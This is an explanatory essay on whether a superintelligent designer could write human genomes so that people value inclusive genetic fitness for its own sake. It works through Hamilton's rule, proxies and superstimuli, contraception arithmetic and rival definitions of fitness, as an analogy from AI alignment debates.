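# Could a superintelligent designer make humans value inclusive genetic fitness for its own sake?

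## The question and the background it needs

An individual's inclusive genetic fitness is its genetic contribution to later generations through its own offspring and through its effects on relatives' offspring, weighted by relatedness. Natural selection built human bodies and brains out of gene variants that did well by this measure. Few people pursue it as a goal, though, and nobody could have done so in its modern form before W. D. Hamilton worked out the concept in the 1960s. A thought experiment from debates about artificial intelligence replaces natural selection with a superintelligence that can write any human genome and wants people to value inclusive genetic fitness for its own sake. Could it make such people, and what would their genomes have to do?

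To succeed, the designer must produce people who are about as intelligent as people are now and whose main terminal goal is inclusive genetic fitness. An animal that breeds on instinct and could never understand what fitness is does not count, however many offspring it has. A terminal goal is something a person values for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is one a person pursues because it helps achieve another. A man who fathers ten children because his neighbours admire large families has only an instrumental goal, since he wants the admiration and will stop when the fashion changes. The designer's people may also enjoy music, as long as they put fitness first when the two conflict.

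Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, proposes a test in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022). He asks readers whether they would agree to die on the spot if an entity made of the same atoms took their place and did as much as those atoms allow to promote the inclusive fitness of the reader's own genes. Nearly everyone would refuse, including people who adore their children. Someone who valued inclusive genetic fitness for its own sake, as the designer intends, should consider a credible offer of this kind close to the best anyone could make.

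### Natural selection and Hamilton's rule

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich use the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for selection: individuals vary, some variants leave more offspring than others, and offspring inherit the differences. When these conditions hold, the variants that reproduce better become more common without any plan. We can call this "blind selection" to distinguish it from selection by a breeder or a god.

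Natural selection favors a trait only for its effect on inclusive genetic fitness. In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and co-founder of MIRI, gives the example of steel skin, which is pointless if it reduces an organism's reproductive capacity by 1%. A 1% loss per generation, compounded over 1,000 generations, multiplies the ratio of carriers to non-carriers by 0.99^1,000, or about 1/23,000. In humans, that takes about 25,000 years, a short time by evolutionary standards.

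Counting only an individual's own offspring leaves a puzzle, and Rubin (2024), in *Inclusive Fitness and Kin Selection*, starts from it. In eusocial species, such as ants and honeybees, some individuals do not reproduce at all. How could selection favour a variant whose carriers leave no young? Hamilton's answer was that relatives tend to carry the same variants, so a variant can spread by causing its carriers to help their kin. It spreads when

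rb > c

where c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number of extra offspring the relative has because of the help, and r is their relatedness: the probability, above the population average, that the two share a gene variant. For full siblings r is one half. For first cousins it is one eighth.

If a woman forgoes having one child, and her help lets her full sister raise three children who would otherwise have died, then rb is ½ × 3 = 1.5 and c is 1, so selection favours the helping. Counting expected copies of a rare variant that she carries gives the same result. Her own child would have had a one-half chance of inheriting it. Her sister has a one-half chance of carrying it and, if she does, a one-half chance of passing it to each child, so each niece or nephew has a one-quarter chance of inheriting it. The three children together carry an expected three quarters of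 a copy, which is more than the half copy she gave up. If she had done the same for a cousin, rb would have been only 3/8, and selection would have worked against the helping.

Two details of the rule are easy to get wrong. b includes only the difference that the help made, so nephews who would have lived anyway add nothing to their aunt's inclusive fitness. Relatedness measures shared variation within a breeding population, not overall genetic similarity. Yudkowsky points out that people share about 95% of their genes with chimpanzees but have no fitness reason to raise one. Biologists also define fitness in more than one way, and the choice matters once a designer has to build one of those definitions into a brain.

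### Proxies and reward signals

Blind selection gave animals a large collection of proxies instead of a concern for fitness. A proxy is something that went along with fitness in the past and that the animal pursues in its place. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives squirrels as an example. Squirrels that felt some urge to hide nuts survived more winters, and their descendants now hoard compulsively, probably without knowing that hoarding provides food later. A few studies suggest that squirrels fail to recover more than 70% of what they bury, apparently mostly because they forget where they put it.

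Many proxies work through a reward signal, an internal signal that strengthens the behaviour or thoughts that preceded it. Such rewards can lead an animal to do things that help it reproduce much later. Sugary food eaten in autumn turns into fat, which carries the animal through winter so that it can mate in spring and have young in summer. No ordinary animal can follow that chain, but as Yudkowsky puts it, the reward needs only a long-distance correlation with reproduction so long as it has a short-distance correlation with behaviour. The apple tastes good when the animal eats it, so the brain only has to work out how to get more apples.

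Relying on proxies for fitness is simple, but it fails easily. Sweetness tracked nutrition and nutrition tracked fitness, and a change in the environment can break either link. A superstimulus is an artificial or exaggerated cue that triggers an innate drive more strongly than the natural object does. LessWrong's *Evolution*, an index page on the online forum where most of this debate has taken place, gives the example of a candy bar, which contains more sugar, salt and fat than any food that existed when human taste evolved. Contraception breaks the link between sex and offspring even more completely.

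### What a genome specifies and what a brain learns

The human genome has about three billion letters, which fit in less than a gigabyte, while an adult brain has roughly a hundred trillion connections between its cells. The genome therefore cannot list the connections one by one. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a dialogue between the AI writer Jacob Cannell and a critic, explains that the genome instead sets the brain's initial architecture and the rule by which it learns. Most of what an adult knows comes from within-lifetime learning, meaning learning from experience.

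Hunger and sexual desire are innate drives, which need little learning because the genome builds their basis. The genome can also make sweetness rewarding, because the tongue has receptors for sugar and a fixed nerve pathway can connect them to the reward system. But no sense organ responds to inclusive fitness, the relatedness-weighted number of descendants that an action will cause.

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* explains that even for people to want healthy food as such, rather than just tasty food, selection would have had to produce three sets of genes: some to supply a concept of health, some to supply knowledge of how a food's look and taste show its healthiness, and some to connect this knowledge to appetite. Genes that connect the taste of sugar to appetite were far easier to evolve. Valuing inclusive fitness would take the same three sets of genes, with a much more abstract concept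 in place of health.

A designer might let the brain learn the concept instead of building it in. This would require an innate pointer, a genetically built mechanism that attaches motivation to a concept the brain learns later. Newly hatched goslings have a crude version. Their genes make them follow whatever large moving thing they meet soon after hatching, which is normally their mother, even though the genes contain no description of her. It is much harder to say whether a similar mechanism could attach motivation to a concept from population genetics.

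Timing makes the problem worse, because many other motives already guide behavior by the time anyone can understand fitness. An infant wants warmth, food and company years before it can understand what a gene is. Our ancestors also had desires for hundreds of millions of years before anybody had the concept of fitness.

### Three designers

How hard this is depends on the designer. Peter Barnett's post *Trying to align humans with inclusive genetic fitness*, dated 11 January 2024 on LessWrong, gives a version of the thought experiment with an actual designer. Barnett imagines a god who is omnipotent but only as clever as a present-day human, and who wants humans with their current intelligence to care about fitness above all else. The table places this god between blind selection, which is not literally a designer, and the superintelligence.

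| | Blind selection | Barnett's god | The superintelligent designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight | None | That of a present-day human | Far beyond any human's |
| Powers | Mutation and recombination supply variants; those that reproduce well spread | Unlimited force over people: killing, cloning, threats, even time travel | Free choice of the whole genome |
| Knowledge of which genetic changes would work | None | Very little | Whatever a superintelligence could work out |
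| Main limit | Each change has to pay its way soon; no redesign of the whole | Has to shape people by breeding and upbringing | The genome has to grow into a human brain of ordinary intelligence |

Barnett's god has the physical power to rewrite a genome or rewire a brain, but Barnett rules out direct rewiring because present-day humans do not know which changes to make and the god knows no more than they do. The god therefore has to work from outside, by breeding from the people who behave as desired or by surrounding children with a culture that prizes fitness. Barnett finds a weakness in every such scheme he tries and concludes that the task seems difficult.

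The superintelligent version removes that limit. If a breeding programme produces people who merely love babies or fear the god, then breeding was a poor way to search for the right genome, which may still exist. A superintelligent designer can tell what any genome would produce, so the open question is whether some genome would yield people who value inclusive genetic fitness for its own sake, and what sort of brain they would have.

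Yudkowsky holds that an agent that reasons purely from fitness is possible in principle, and *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* grants the same for a squirrel that stores nuts as one step in a plan to pass on its genes. Both concede this even though they stress how badly evolution failed to instill such a goal. Neither offers a design, however, and many things that nobody could specify are possible in principle.

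### From the Evolution Fairy to the 2025 book

The puzzle predates all of these posts. On the last day of 2003, Wei Dai asked SL4, a mailing list on advanced AI, "Why are we not faithful servants of our genes?" He reprints the message in *My 2003 Post on the Evolutionary Argument for AI Misalignment* (2026). Part of his answer was that technology such as birth control had made it easy to bypass inborn desires. He also argued that, since the printing press, ideas hostile to reproduction had been spreading too fast for genes, or the traditions that favour fertility, to build up defences against them.

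The Evolution Fairy, the thought experiment's best-known character, comes from Yudkowsky's essay of November 2007. The fairy is a mocking personification of natural selection who cares only about how many copies a gene makes. The puzzle is why such a fairy would make creatures who invent condoms. Yudkowsky says a human engineer who had just built a brain capable of planning would have thrown out the old reward machinery and told the brain directly that fatty food and sex usually improve fitness. Selection cannot rebuild a whole system at once, so it added planning to a brain that already ran on rewards, and the brain used the new ability to get more of them. The superintelligent designer is in effect that engineer, with enough knowledge to do the job.

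Interest revived in 2022, when Soares made human evolution the central analogy for what he called the sharp left turn, a stage at which an AI's abilities suddenly generalise but its good behaviour does not. That July, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* that genes cannot directly access the concepts a brain learns. Turner was trying to explain how human values arise, but a limit on what genes can specify would also apply to a designer who works by writing genes.

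The replies of 2023 made two different arguments. Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argued that human ability leapt when brains began to pass substantial knowledge on to their successors, and that AI training had no comparable leap ahead of it. Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, denied that evolution had failed. He estimated that humans have more than 10,000 times as many gene copies as a typical great ape species. His critic in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* answered that people plainly leave fewer copies of their genes than they could, and often know it. But the critic came to think that it makes little sense to credit evolution with a utility function (a ranking of outcomes to maximise), since evolution does not plan. This objection does not apply to the superintelligent designer, because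 it has goals.

Barnett's post followed in January 2024. Two months later, Katja Grace (2024), in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?*, questioned the usual account, in which selection gave humans a set of urges but no deeper commitment to fitness. Zack M. Davis (2024), in *The Standard Analogy*, presented the dispute as a dialogue in which the pessimist says he keeps bringing up evolution because it is the only known case of an outer optimisation process producing a general intelligence.

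Yudkowsky and Soares then presented the analogy to general readers in the fourth chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, "You Don't Get What You Train For". The chapter has an online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 4*. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares explained that a taste for sugar and fat once led people to eat well, but then people invented Oreos and Doritos. Critics have disputed the analogy more than the facts about humans. In *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, peralice (2026) calls the analogy's flaws irreparable but partly agrees with the conclusion people draw from it. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy*, another reply to the book, compares AI training to the work of a breeder, who has a purpose and some foresight but has to choose among the animals available. Barnett's god is in roughly the same position, because he can pick out the people he likes but doesn't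 know what to write in their genomes.

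## Stating the goal exactly: what should people be made to care about?

Before writing any genome, the designer has to decide what its people should want. "As many descendants as possible" is too vague to act on. A woman could aim to have as many children as she can, or as many surviving grandchildren. She could also count the extra nephews and nieces who are alive because of her, as Hamilton did. She could try to increase her gene variants' share of the population, or the total number of copies of her genes. For most of human history, much the same way of life served all five aims, but the designer has to choose between them because its people will be clever enough to find cases where they conflict.

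When a family is short of food, having more children can mean having fewer grandchildren. If a mother has ten children, and only three grow up and have two children each, she has six grandchildren. If she has four and feeds them well enough that they all grow up and have two each, she has eight. A person who valued only births would still choose to have ten. Counting grandchildren is better, but it leaves out relatives who aren't direct descendants. An infertile woman who valued only grandchildren would have nothing to work for, even though she could help her brother bring up children who carry many of her gene variants.

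### Who gets the credit for a child

An infertile aunt can still increase her inclusive fitness as Hamilton defined it. He assigned each gain or loss in reproduction to the individual whose behaviour caused it, as *Natural selection. VII. History and interpretation of kin selection theory* (2013) explains. If her help lets her brother raise two more children, they count towards her inclusive fitness. Hamilton also subtracted whatever an individual owed to help from others, so those two children don't count towards her brother's.

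Leaving out offspring that others helped an individual raise may suit a biologist who wants to know whether a gene will spread, but it is an odd thing for a father to want. *The Strategic Reference Gene* (2018) compares Hamilton's measure, which leaves them out, with a "folk" version that counts them. When the effects of different individuals' behaviour add up, someone maximizing either measure would behave the same way. Otherwise, the best behaviour can differ between the two. Suppose one of two siblings will help the other at no cost, producing two extra offspring. In the folk version, the sibling who receives the help gains 2 and the helper gains ½ × 2 = 1, so each should prefer to receive it. Hamilton's version doesn't credit the recipient with those two offspring, so the recipient gains 0 and the helper still gains 1. Anyone maximizing Hamilton's version would therefore rather help than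 be helped, however distant the relative.

The designer should therefore use the folk version. People would then want to have children of their own, no matter who helped raise them, and to help their relatives have more children, with those extra children weighted by relatedness.

### Share of the gene pool or number of copies

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell argued that human evolution had been a success, which he measured by the number of copies of the genes that define humans. Critics in the comments objected that selection favours genes that increase their relative frequency (their share of the gene pool), whatever happens to the total number of copies.

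A commenter called TekhneMakre illustrated the difference with two imaginary genes. Carriers of gene A reproduce slightly more than other members of their species, but each copy of the gene makes all members, carriers or not, reproduce slightly less. Carriers of gene B reproduce slightly less than other members, but each copy makes all members reproduce slightly more. Gene A spreads to every member of the species, even if the species then dies out, and gene B disappears.

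For example, suppose carriers of A average 2.02 children and non-carriers average 2, and A then becomes common enough to cut everyone's number by a tenth. Carriers now average 1.818 children and non-carriers 1.8. The population is shrinking, but A's share keeps rising, because the harm reduces everyone's number by the same proportion and carriers still have 1% more children than non-carriers.

Another commenter objected that under this standard, a gene that cut a population from a million to ten could get a perfect score as long as all ten carried it, which looks plainly like an evolutionary failure. Cannell replied to the example that selection also works on whole groups and species, so a gene like A creates pressure for defences against it. His critics agreed that some group and species selection happens, but held that the vast majority of selection is between variants within one gene pool.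 TekhneMakre added that the example assumes a habitat with room for only so many animals, and that selection comes closer to favouring total copies while a population can still grow. This seems to concede too much, because a harm that everyone shares cancels out in a growing population too.

The critics are right about what selection does within a species, but the designer can choose a different goal and has a good reason to. Suppose a man fathered three of the 1,000 children born in his district, or 0.3%. If he has three more, his share rises to 6 in 1,003, just under 0.6%. If he instead prevents 500 strangers' births, it rises to 3 in 500, or exactly 0.6%. So if he values only his share of the gene pool, he does slightly better by preventing those births than by having three more children.

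A man who valued the total number of copies of his genes would have no such motive. He would want strangers to have large families, because they carry most of the same genes. Inclusive fitness falls between these two goals. In a large population, a stranger's relatedness to him is about zero, so the stranger's children count neither for nor against his inclusive fitness.

### Do descendants need DNA?

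In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Nate Soares asks whether parents would protest if their children were going to give up their biological bodies and move to silicon. He expects that most would go on loving their children, which suggests that they don't care about genomes as such. Alex Turner objected in a comment that inclusive genetic fitness might not have to involve genomes. Our ancestors could pass on their genetic information only as DNA, so their history fits the goals "copies of my genome" and "copies of the same information in any medium" equally well.

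A commenter on Cannell's post listed several counting rules that fit the history of evolution to date. One rule counts physical DNA molecules. Another adds DNA in accurate simulations, and a third adds any format that works the way DNA does. If people upload their minds, the count under the strictest rule could fall to zero while the count under the loosest one rose sharply.

Soares agrees that evolution is not coherent enough to have wanted one of these over another, so there may be no fact about which goal humans failed to acquire. The designer can choose one, but the choice will affect how its people behave. A mother who valued DNA molecules would try to stop her children from uploading themselves. A mother who valued the information in the DNA would ask whether the upload stored her gene variants and would pass them on to any new minds it made. Neither mother would value an upload that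 kept her daughter's memories but discarded the genome.

Biotechnology raises similar questions without uploading. Embryo editing is the easiest case because relatedness comes in degrees. Suppose a clinic can raise a child's chance of growing up from 50% to 90% by replacing 1% of the variants the father would have passed on. His expected contribution rises from 0.5 of an ordinary child to 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891, so he should accept. If the clinic replaced all of his variants with a stranger's, the child would contribute nothing to his fitness, even if he raised it as his own, but a simple count of his children would treat both cases the same.

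A child inherits half of a parent's genetic variants and a clone has all of them, so one clone adds as much to inclusive fitness as two children. People with this goal ought to prefer cloning to sexual reproduction if both take the same resources and clones are as likely as children to survive and reproduce. If the goal were instead to have many children, it would be unclear whether a clone counts, since a clone is genetically the parent's identical twin, born later.

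A count of total copies goes most badly wrong with stored tissue. A frozen skin cell contains a full genome, but it will never have offspring unless somebody grows a person from it. If every cell counts, a large tumour also raises a man's total. The designer can avoid this by counting people instead of cells. A frozen sample then counts only in proportion to the chance that it will one day become a person.

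### Does selection make animals maximise any one quantity?

The designer could take the definition of the goal from biology if natural selection had made animals behave as though they were pursuing one exact quantity. According to the University of Bristol's description of *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, the philosopher Samir Okasha asks how biologists can identify the "goal" that evolved organisms will behave as if they are pursuing. Inclusive fitness, the answer many biologists would give, is mathematically justified only under certain conditions.

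The biologist Alan Grafen's "formal Darwinism" is the best-known attempt to prove that selection leads organisms to act as if they were maximising their inclusive fitness. It tries to link changes in gene frequency to an individual's choice of the best strategy. Grafen's 2006 argument assumes that the effect of one animal's action does not depend on what other animals do. This assumption fails in ordinary cases such as two wolves that can bring down a deer together but not alone, because the value of each wolf's help depends on whether the other helps.

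Lehmann and Rousset (2020), in *When Do Individuals Maximize Their Inclusive Fitness?*, add that Grafen followed a single copy of a mutant gene through only one generation. They say that, strictly speaking, he did not prove that anything is maximised, though his conclusions hold once later generations are included. *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* (2015) is more critical and concludes that formal Darwinism has not established a biologically significant maximisation principle. It recommends looking for principles that hold under stated conditions, then checking whether those conditions held when a particular trait evolved.

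Lehmann, Alger and Weibull (2015), in *Does evolution lead to maximizing behavior?*, dropped the assumption that effects add up. Their model has infinitely many patches of land, each with the same number of adults. Every individual inherits its behaviour unchanged from a single parent, and some of the young migrate to other patches. They call a strategy uninvadable if every mutant that departs from it dies out. They asked whether any goal would lead individuals who freely pursued it to settle on exactly the uninvadable strategies.

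The textbook version of inclusive fitness, an individual's own fitness plus everyone else's weighted by relatedness, does not work as a goal in general. In one example, two neighbours affect each other's fertility and few of the young migrate. With some numbers, maximisers of inclusive fitness would not settle on the uninvadable strategy, and with others they settle on a strategy that mutants can invade. Relatedness depends on who reproduced in earlier generations, so a strategy can change the relatedness that is supposed to guide it. Average relatedness also leaves out much of the detail of who descends from whom. A more elaborate goal, in which each individual considers what would happen if some of its neighbours behaved as it does, did better but also failed in general.

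There are two important exceptions. The first is when all the young scatter, so that neighbours are no more related than strangers. Individuals then behave as if they were maximising their personal fitness. The second is weak selection, where behaviour affects reproduction only slightly. For this case, Lehmann and colleagues found a goal that works for social interactions of any complexity, provided that the behaviour affects either fertility or survival but not both, and does not affect migration.

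For two neighbours this goal has three parts. An individual cares about its own payoff, about what each would get if the other behaved the same way, and about how far ahead of its neighbour it is. In the version of the model where one adult per patch dies at a time, their formulas give these weights:

| Share of young that migrate | Own payoff | Payoff if both behave alike | Lead over the neighbour |
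|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Half | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| One tenth | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.12 |

So even where selection produces something like a goal, what that goal is depends on how far the young travel. The last column comes from competition for space, and it resembles the motive of the man who wanted fewer strangers' children in his district.

Lehmann and Rousset extended the analysis to populations with different classes of individual, such as queens and workers. They argue that in general inclusive fitness is a property of the average carrier of a gene variant, not of any one animal, since no animal controls the past events that determine relatedness. Under weak selection, though, each individual appears to maximise its own inclusive fitness as long as everyone else does the same. An observer can work out this quantity without knowing anyone's genes, which also makes it practical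 as a human goal, since a man can know who his sister is without genetic sequencing.

Defenders of inclusive fitness mostly accept these limits. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, concede that nobody has shown that animals maximise inclusive fitness in a fully general model, but argue that it is nearly indispensable to social biology. *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness* considers mutants that depart from normal behaviour only occasionally. If two relatives each do so independently 1% of the time, both do so in only one of every 10,000 encounters, so interactions between the two departures hardly matter and their effects are nearly additive.

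According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Okasha thinks organisms are good examples of agents because their parts serve a single purpose, enhancing fitness. But he denies that selection typically produces adaptations, because it does so only in models with restrictive assumptions. Gardner (2019) replies that people solve many logical problems much more easily when the problems involve agents with goals, so biologists who think in those terms notice effects they would otherwise miss.

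All of this work is about animals that behave as if they had a goal, so it cannot show whether a person could hold fitness as a terminal goal. It does show that selection supplies no single definition of the goal for every circumstance, and that inclusive fitness makes the most sense as an individual's goal when the individual can take relatedness as given. Lehmann and Rousset also point out that once crowding limits a population and no mutant can invade it, average inclusive fitness equals 1, so people who pursued fitness perfectly on a full planet would, on average, only replace themselves.

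### Four life plans

A hypothetical man with no children can follow only one of four plans. He can raise three children, help his full sister raise four more children than she would otherwise have had, father fifty children as a sperm donor, or freeze a million samples of his cells. In this example, every child grows up and has two children. The donor's recipients would otherwise have used unrelated donors, so his donations don't increase the population. Without him, the next generation would have a million people, with room for a few more.

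The table uses the folk version of inclusive fitness, in which each of his own children counts as 1. The share column is based on a rare variant of which he carries one copy. Each of his children has a one-half chance of inheriting it, and each of his sister's children has a one-quarter chance. The last column follows Cannell in counting genes that all humans have, with each additional person or frozen sample adding one copy.

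| Plan | Children | Grandchildren | Inclusive fitness | Rise in the rare variant's share, per million | Total copies added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise three children | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Help his sister raise four more | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Father fifty donor children | 50 | 100 | 50 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Freeze a million cell samples | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 |

Under four of the definitions, sperm donation ranks first and freezing cells ranks last. Under total copies, freezing cells ranks first and sperm donation ranks last, because the recipients would have had children anyway and those children would have carried the same common genes. If frozen cells don't count, helping his sister ranks first under total copies because it adds the most people.

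His sister's children add nothing to his score in the first two columns, however many there are. Under inclusive fitness he should still raise his own three, unless his help would let her raise seven more. Helping her would then score 3.5, so he should do that instead. Hamilton's original method of counting might even rank raising his own children above sperm donation, since the fifty children survive only because other families raise them.

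Inclusive fitness and share of the gene pool rank these plans in the same order because none of the plans changes the population much. The rankings could differ if he were able to reduce the number of strangers' children. The zero for frozen cells also assumes that nobody will use them. A clone counts as two children, so freezing a million samples would match raising three children if he expected 1.5 clones from them. A man who valued inclusive fitness would want to know whether he could expect that many.

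### A specification the designer could use

The folk version of inclusive fitness fits the thought experiment best. Each person should want, for its own sake, to maximize the number of their children who grow up able to have children themselves, plus the number of extra such children their relatives have because of them, weighted by relatedness. Relatedness comes from the family tree, with adjustments for clones and edited embryos. Frozen tissue counts only for the people likely to come from it.

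An infertile aunt could still pursue this goal, and it would give hardly anyone a reason to sabotage strangers. It is also close to what people in the debate usually mean by "fitness" when they say that humans don't care about it. A population geneticist could still object that selection does not maximise exactly this quantity, but a goal slightly different from the geneticist's definition would be nearly as hard to build into a brain.

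The specification does not settle how people should treat risk. Suppose one family line doubles every generation, while another has an equal chance of quadrupling or dying out each generation. After ten generations, both have an expected 1,024 descendants for each founder, but the risky line has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of still existing. Someone who cares only about the expected number would be indifferent between them. Lehmann and Rousset measure a mutant's success by its geometric growth rate, which favours the steady line.

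It also leaves open how far ahead people should look, since the plan that produces the most grandchildren may not produce the most descendants in a thousand years. And it leaves open whether descendants need DNA. The question wouldn't matter for people living as their ancestors did, but the designer's people will be as intelligent as we are and may one day be able to upload their children.

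## Adjusting existing drives: why contraception and superstimuli defeat the simple designs

The designer could start with two drives that human genomes already build, the desire for sex and tenderness towards babies. Strengthening an existing drive takes far less work than building a concern for an abstract quantity. The simplest designs are a stronger sex drive, an innate aversion to contraception and a stronger response to infants.

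Each of these designs ties a motive to a cue that the brain can detect, and the designer hopes that the cue will be accompanied by the intended outcome. The table lists the easiest way to satisfy each drive without that outcome.

| Design | Cue the brain detects | Outcome the designer wants | Cheapest way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger sex drive | The sensations of sex | Conception and birth | Contraception |
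| Innate aversion to contraception | The feel, taste or sight of a contraceptive | Couples leave conception to chance | A method with no such feel, taste or sight |
| Stronger response to infants | A round face, large eyes, crying | People raise their own and their relatives' children | A puppy, or a stranger's baby |

### A stronger sex drive

For most of human history, couples who wanted sex had to accept a high chance of children, but this is no longer true. In 2021, 874 million of the world's 1.9 billion women aged 15 to 49 were using modern contraception, according to WHO's *Family planning/contraception methods* (2025). The US national health statistics agency, NCHS (2025), found that 54.3% of American women and girls in this age range were using some method in 2022–2023.

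The table compares three hypothetical groups of 100 couples, with every couple having sex 100 times a year. The first group uses no contraception, and the usual textbook estimate is that 85 of the women will become pregnant within a year. The second group uses condoms, for which a chart from the US drug regulator, FDA (2024), gives 13 pregnancies, a figure that allows for couples who use condoms wrongly or forget them. The third group uses contraceptive implants, for which *Global Contraceptive Failure Rates*, an analysis of surveys from 15 countries, estimates 0.3 pregnancies. The last column assumes that four in five pregnancies end in a birth.

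| Method | Acts of sex in the year | Pregnancies | Expected births |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 85 | 68 |
| Condom | 10,000 | 13 | 10.4 |
| Implant | 10,000 | 0.3 | 0.24 |

All three groups get the same reward from their sex drive, but the first has almost 300 times as many births as the third. The exact figures vary between surveys. For instance, the condom failure rate was between 6 and 9 per 100 in the 15 countries, lower than in the FDA's chart. But no plausible correction would close a gap this large.

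Suppose the designer doubles the sex drive and couples have sex twice as often. If every act carries the same small risk, the chance of getting through the year without a pregnancy is squared. For couples using nothing, it falls from 0.15 to about 0.02, so about 98 of the 100 women become pregnant instead of 85. For couples using condoms, pregnancies rise from 13 to about 24, and for those with implants, from 0.3 to 0.6. For the implant group to reach 85 pregnancies, couples would need to have sex about 630 times as often, or more than 170 times a day. Even this calculation overstates the effect of more sex, because an implant that works one day will usually work the next.

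A stronger drive doesn't make people give up contraception either. Suppose a couple values a year of sex at 50 units and an unplanned child at −40. Without contraception, abstaining gives them 0 and having sex gives them 50 − 0.85 × 40 = 16, so they have sex. If they valued sex at only 30, having it would give them −4, and they would abstain. So a stronger drive does produce more babies when there is no contraception.

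With an implant, the same couple gets 50 − 0.003 × 40 = 49.88. If the designer doubles their drive, unprotected sex is worth 66 to them and sex with an implant is worth 99.88. The implant's advantage is still 33.88, because the stronger drive adds the same amount to both options. The couple will choose the implant however strong the designer makes the drive, unless they want a child for some other reason.

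The same thing can happen to any drive tied to a cue. The drive serves the designer's purpose only while nobody can produce the cue without the outcome. Once somebody can, the people who feel the drive most strongly have the most to gain from the new method, and intelligent people are good at finding such methods.

### An aversion to contraception

The designer might therefore leave the sex drive alone and make contraception repulsive, which would require the brain to detect contraception. The FDA's chart includes surgery, devices in the womb, rods under the skin, injections, pills, patches, rings, sponges and condoms. These have little in common that people could see, feel or taste. An innate disgust at the feel of latex would put people off most condoms, but they could still use an implant, which a health worker inserts once and which lasts up to three years. They could also be sterilised,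 which takes one procedure and involves nothing unusual during sex afterwards.

Some methods involve no object. The FDA's chart also lists software that tells a couple which days to avoid, with 7 to 8 pregnancies a year per 100 women. Guttmacher Institute's *Failure Rates for the Most Common Contraceptive Methods Have Improved* puts the failure rate of withdrawal at 20%. So a couple with an inborn horror of contraceptive pills, implants and condoms could still abstain, or use withdrawal to cut their chance of a pregnancy this year from 85% to 20%.

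A list of forbidden sensations would also go out of date. The Guttmacher Institute reports that the failure rate across all contraceptive methods in the United States fell from 14.9% in 1995 to 10.3% in 2006–2010, and people are still developing new methods. A designer who could foresee every future method would have less trouble with this, which is one reason to think the task is easy.

The designer could try to make people dislike the idea of contraception rather than how it feels. But a brain has to learn that idea, so this already requires an innate pointer to it. The dislike would also leave out most of the goal. A man could be disgusted by every past and future method of birth control and still not care whether his sister's children live.

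### A stronger response to infants

Adults respond to babies' large heads, big eyes, round cheeks and small noses, a set of features the ethologist Konrad Lorenz called the baby schema. If the designer strengthened this response, parents would probably neglect fewer children, but the features don't show whose baby it is. Birds have a similar problem, since a hen will raise ducklings if a farmer puts duck eggs under her.

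Puppies and kittens share many of the features that make babies appealing, such as a round face and large eyes. A person with twice the normal response to those features would be twice as pleased by a puppy, which costs far less than a child. He could also take a job in a nursery and spend all day with other people's babies. Neither would increase his inclusive fitness. Before anyone bred small dogs or ran nurseries, most of the babies people met belonged to their family or neighbours, so the response did not have to be more selective.

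### Cues stronger than the real thing

People can also exaggerate a cue until it becomes a superstimulus. The ethologist Niko Tinbergen collected the classic cases in *The Study of Instinct* (1951). An oystercatcher given a choice between its own egg and a giant model tried to sit on the model, though the bird could hardly climb onto it. Ringed plovers, which lay light brown eggs with darker spots, preferred white models with black spots.

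Tinbergen also studied herring gulls. A newly hatched chick pecks at the red spot on its parent's yellow bill, and the parent responds by bringing up food. Tinbergen found that chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with three white bands than at a lifelike model of a gull's head. The rod looks nothing like a gull to a person, but it has more red and sharper contrast than any bill.

These preferences make sense if the bird's brain follows a rule such as "the larger egg is better". The rule only had to rank the eggs in real nests, where larger ones were usually healthier. No egg was ever the size of a football, so there was no selection for an upper limit. The designer could add a limit, but people would then make the most appealing fake that fits within it.

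The best-known example arose in the wild. *Beetles on the Bottle* (Gwynne and Rentz, 1983) reported that males of the Australian jewel beetle *Julodimorpha bakewelli* were trying to mate with beer bottles. The two biologists had noticed a male on a discarded "stubby", a squat brown bottle, and then found others. According to WGBH's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013), they then set four bottles on open ground where flying males could see them, and two attracted beetles within 30 minutes. Six males mounted the bottles in total. One stayed on while ants bit his genitals, and none left until the biologists removed them.

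Gwynne and Rentz suggested that the males were attracted by the brown colour of the glass and the light reflected from its small bumps, which resemble the colour and texture of a female's wing cases. A bottle is much bigger than a female and has more of both. Beer was not the attraction, since the bottles were dry and the males ignored the open end.

The mistake can be fatal. In an interview for Live Science's *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles*, Rentz recalled that ants were dragging beetles off the bottles and that pieces of many beetles lay around the more attractive bottles. Gwynne said he had never heard of a female making this kind of error. He explained that sperm takes little to produce, so a male loses little from an occasional wasted mating, while a female loses much more. A crude cue can persist under selection as long as mistakes are rare and do little harm, but discarded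 bottles made them common. The field test involved six males at one site and did not measure how many fewer offspring the beetles had.

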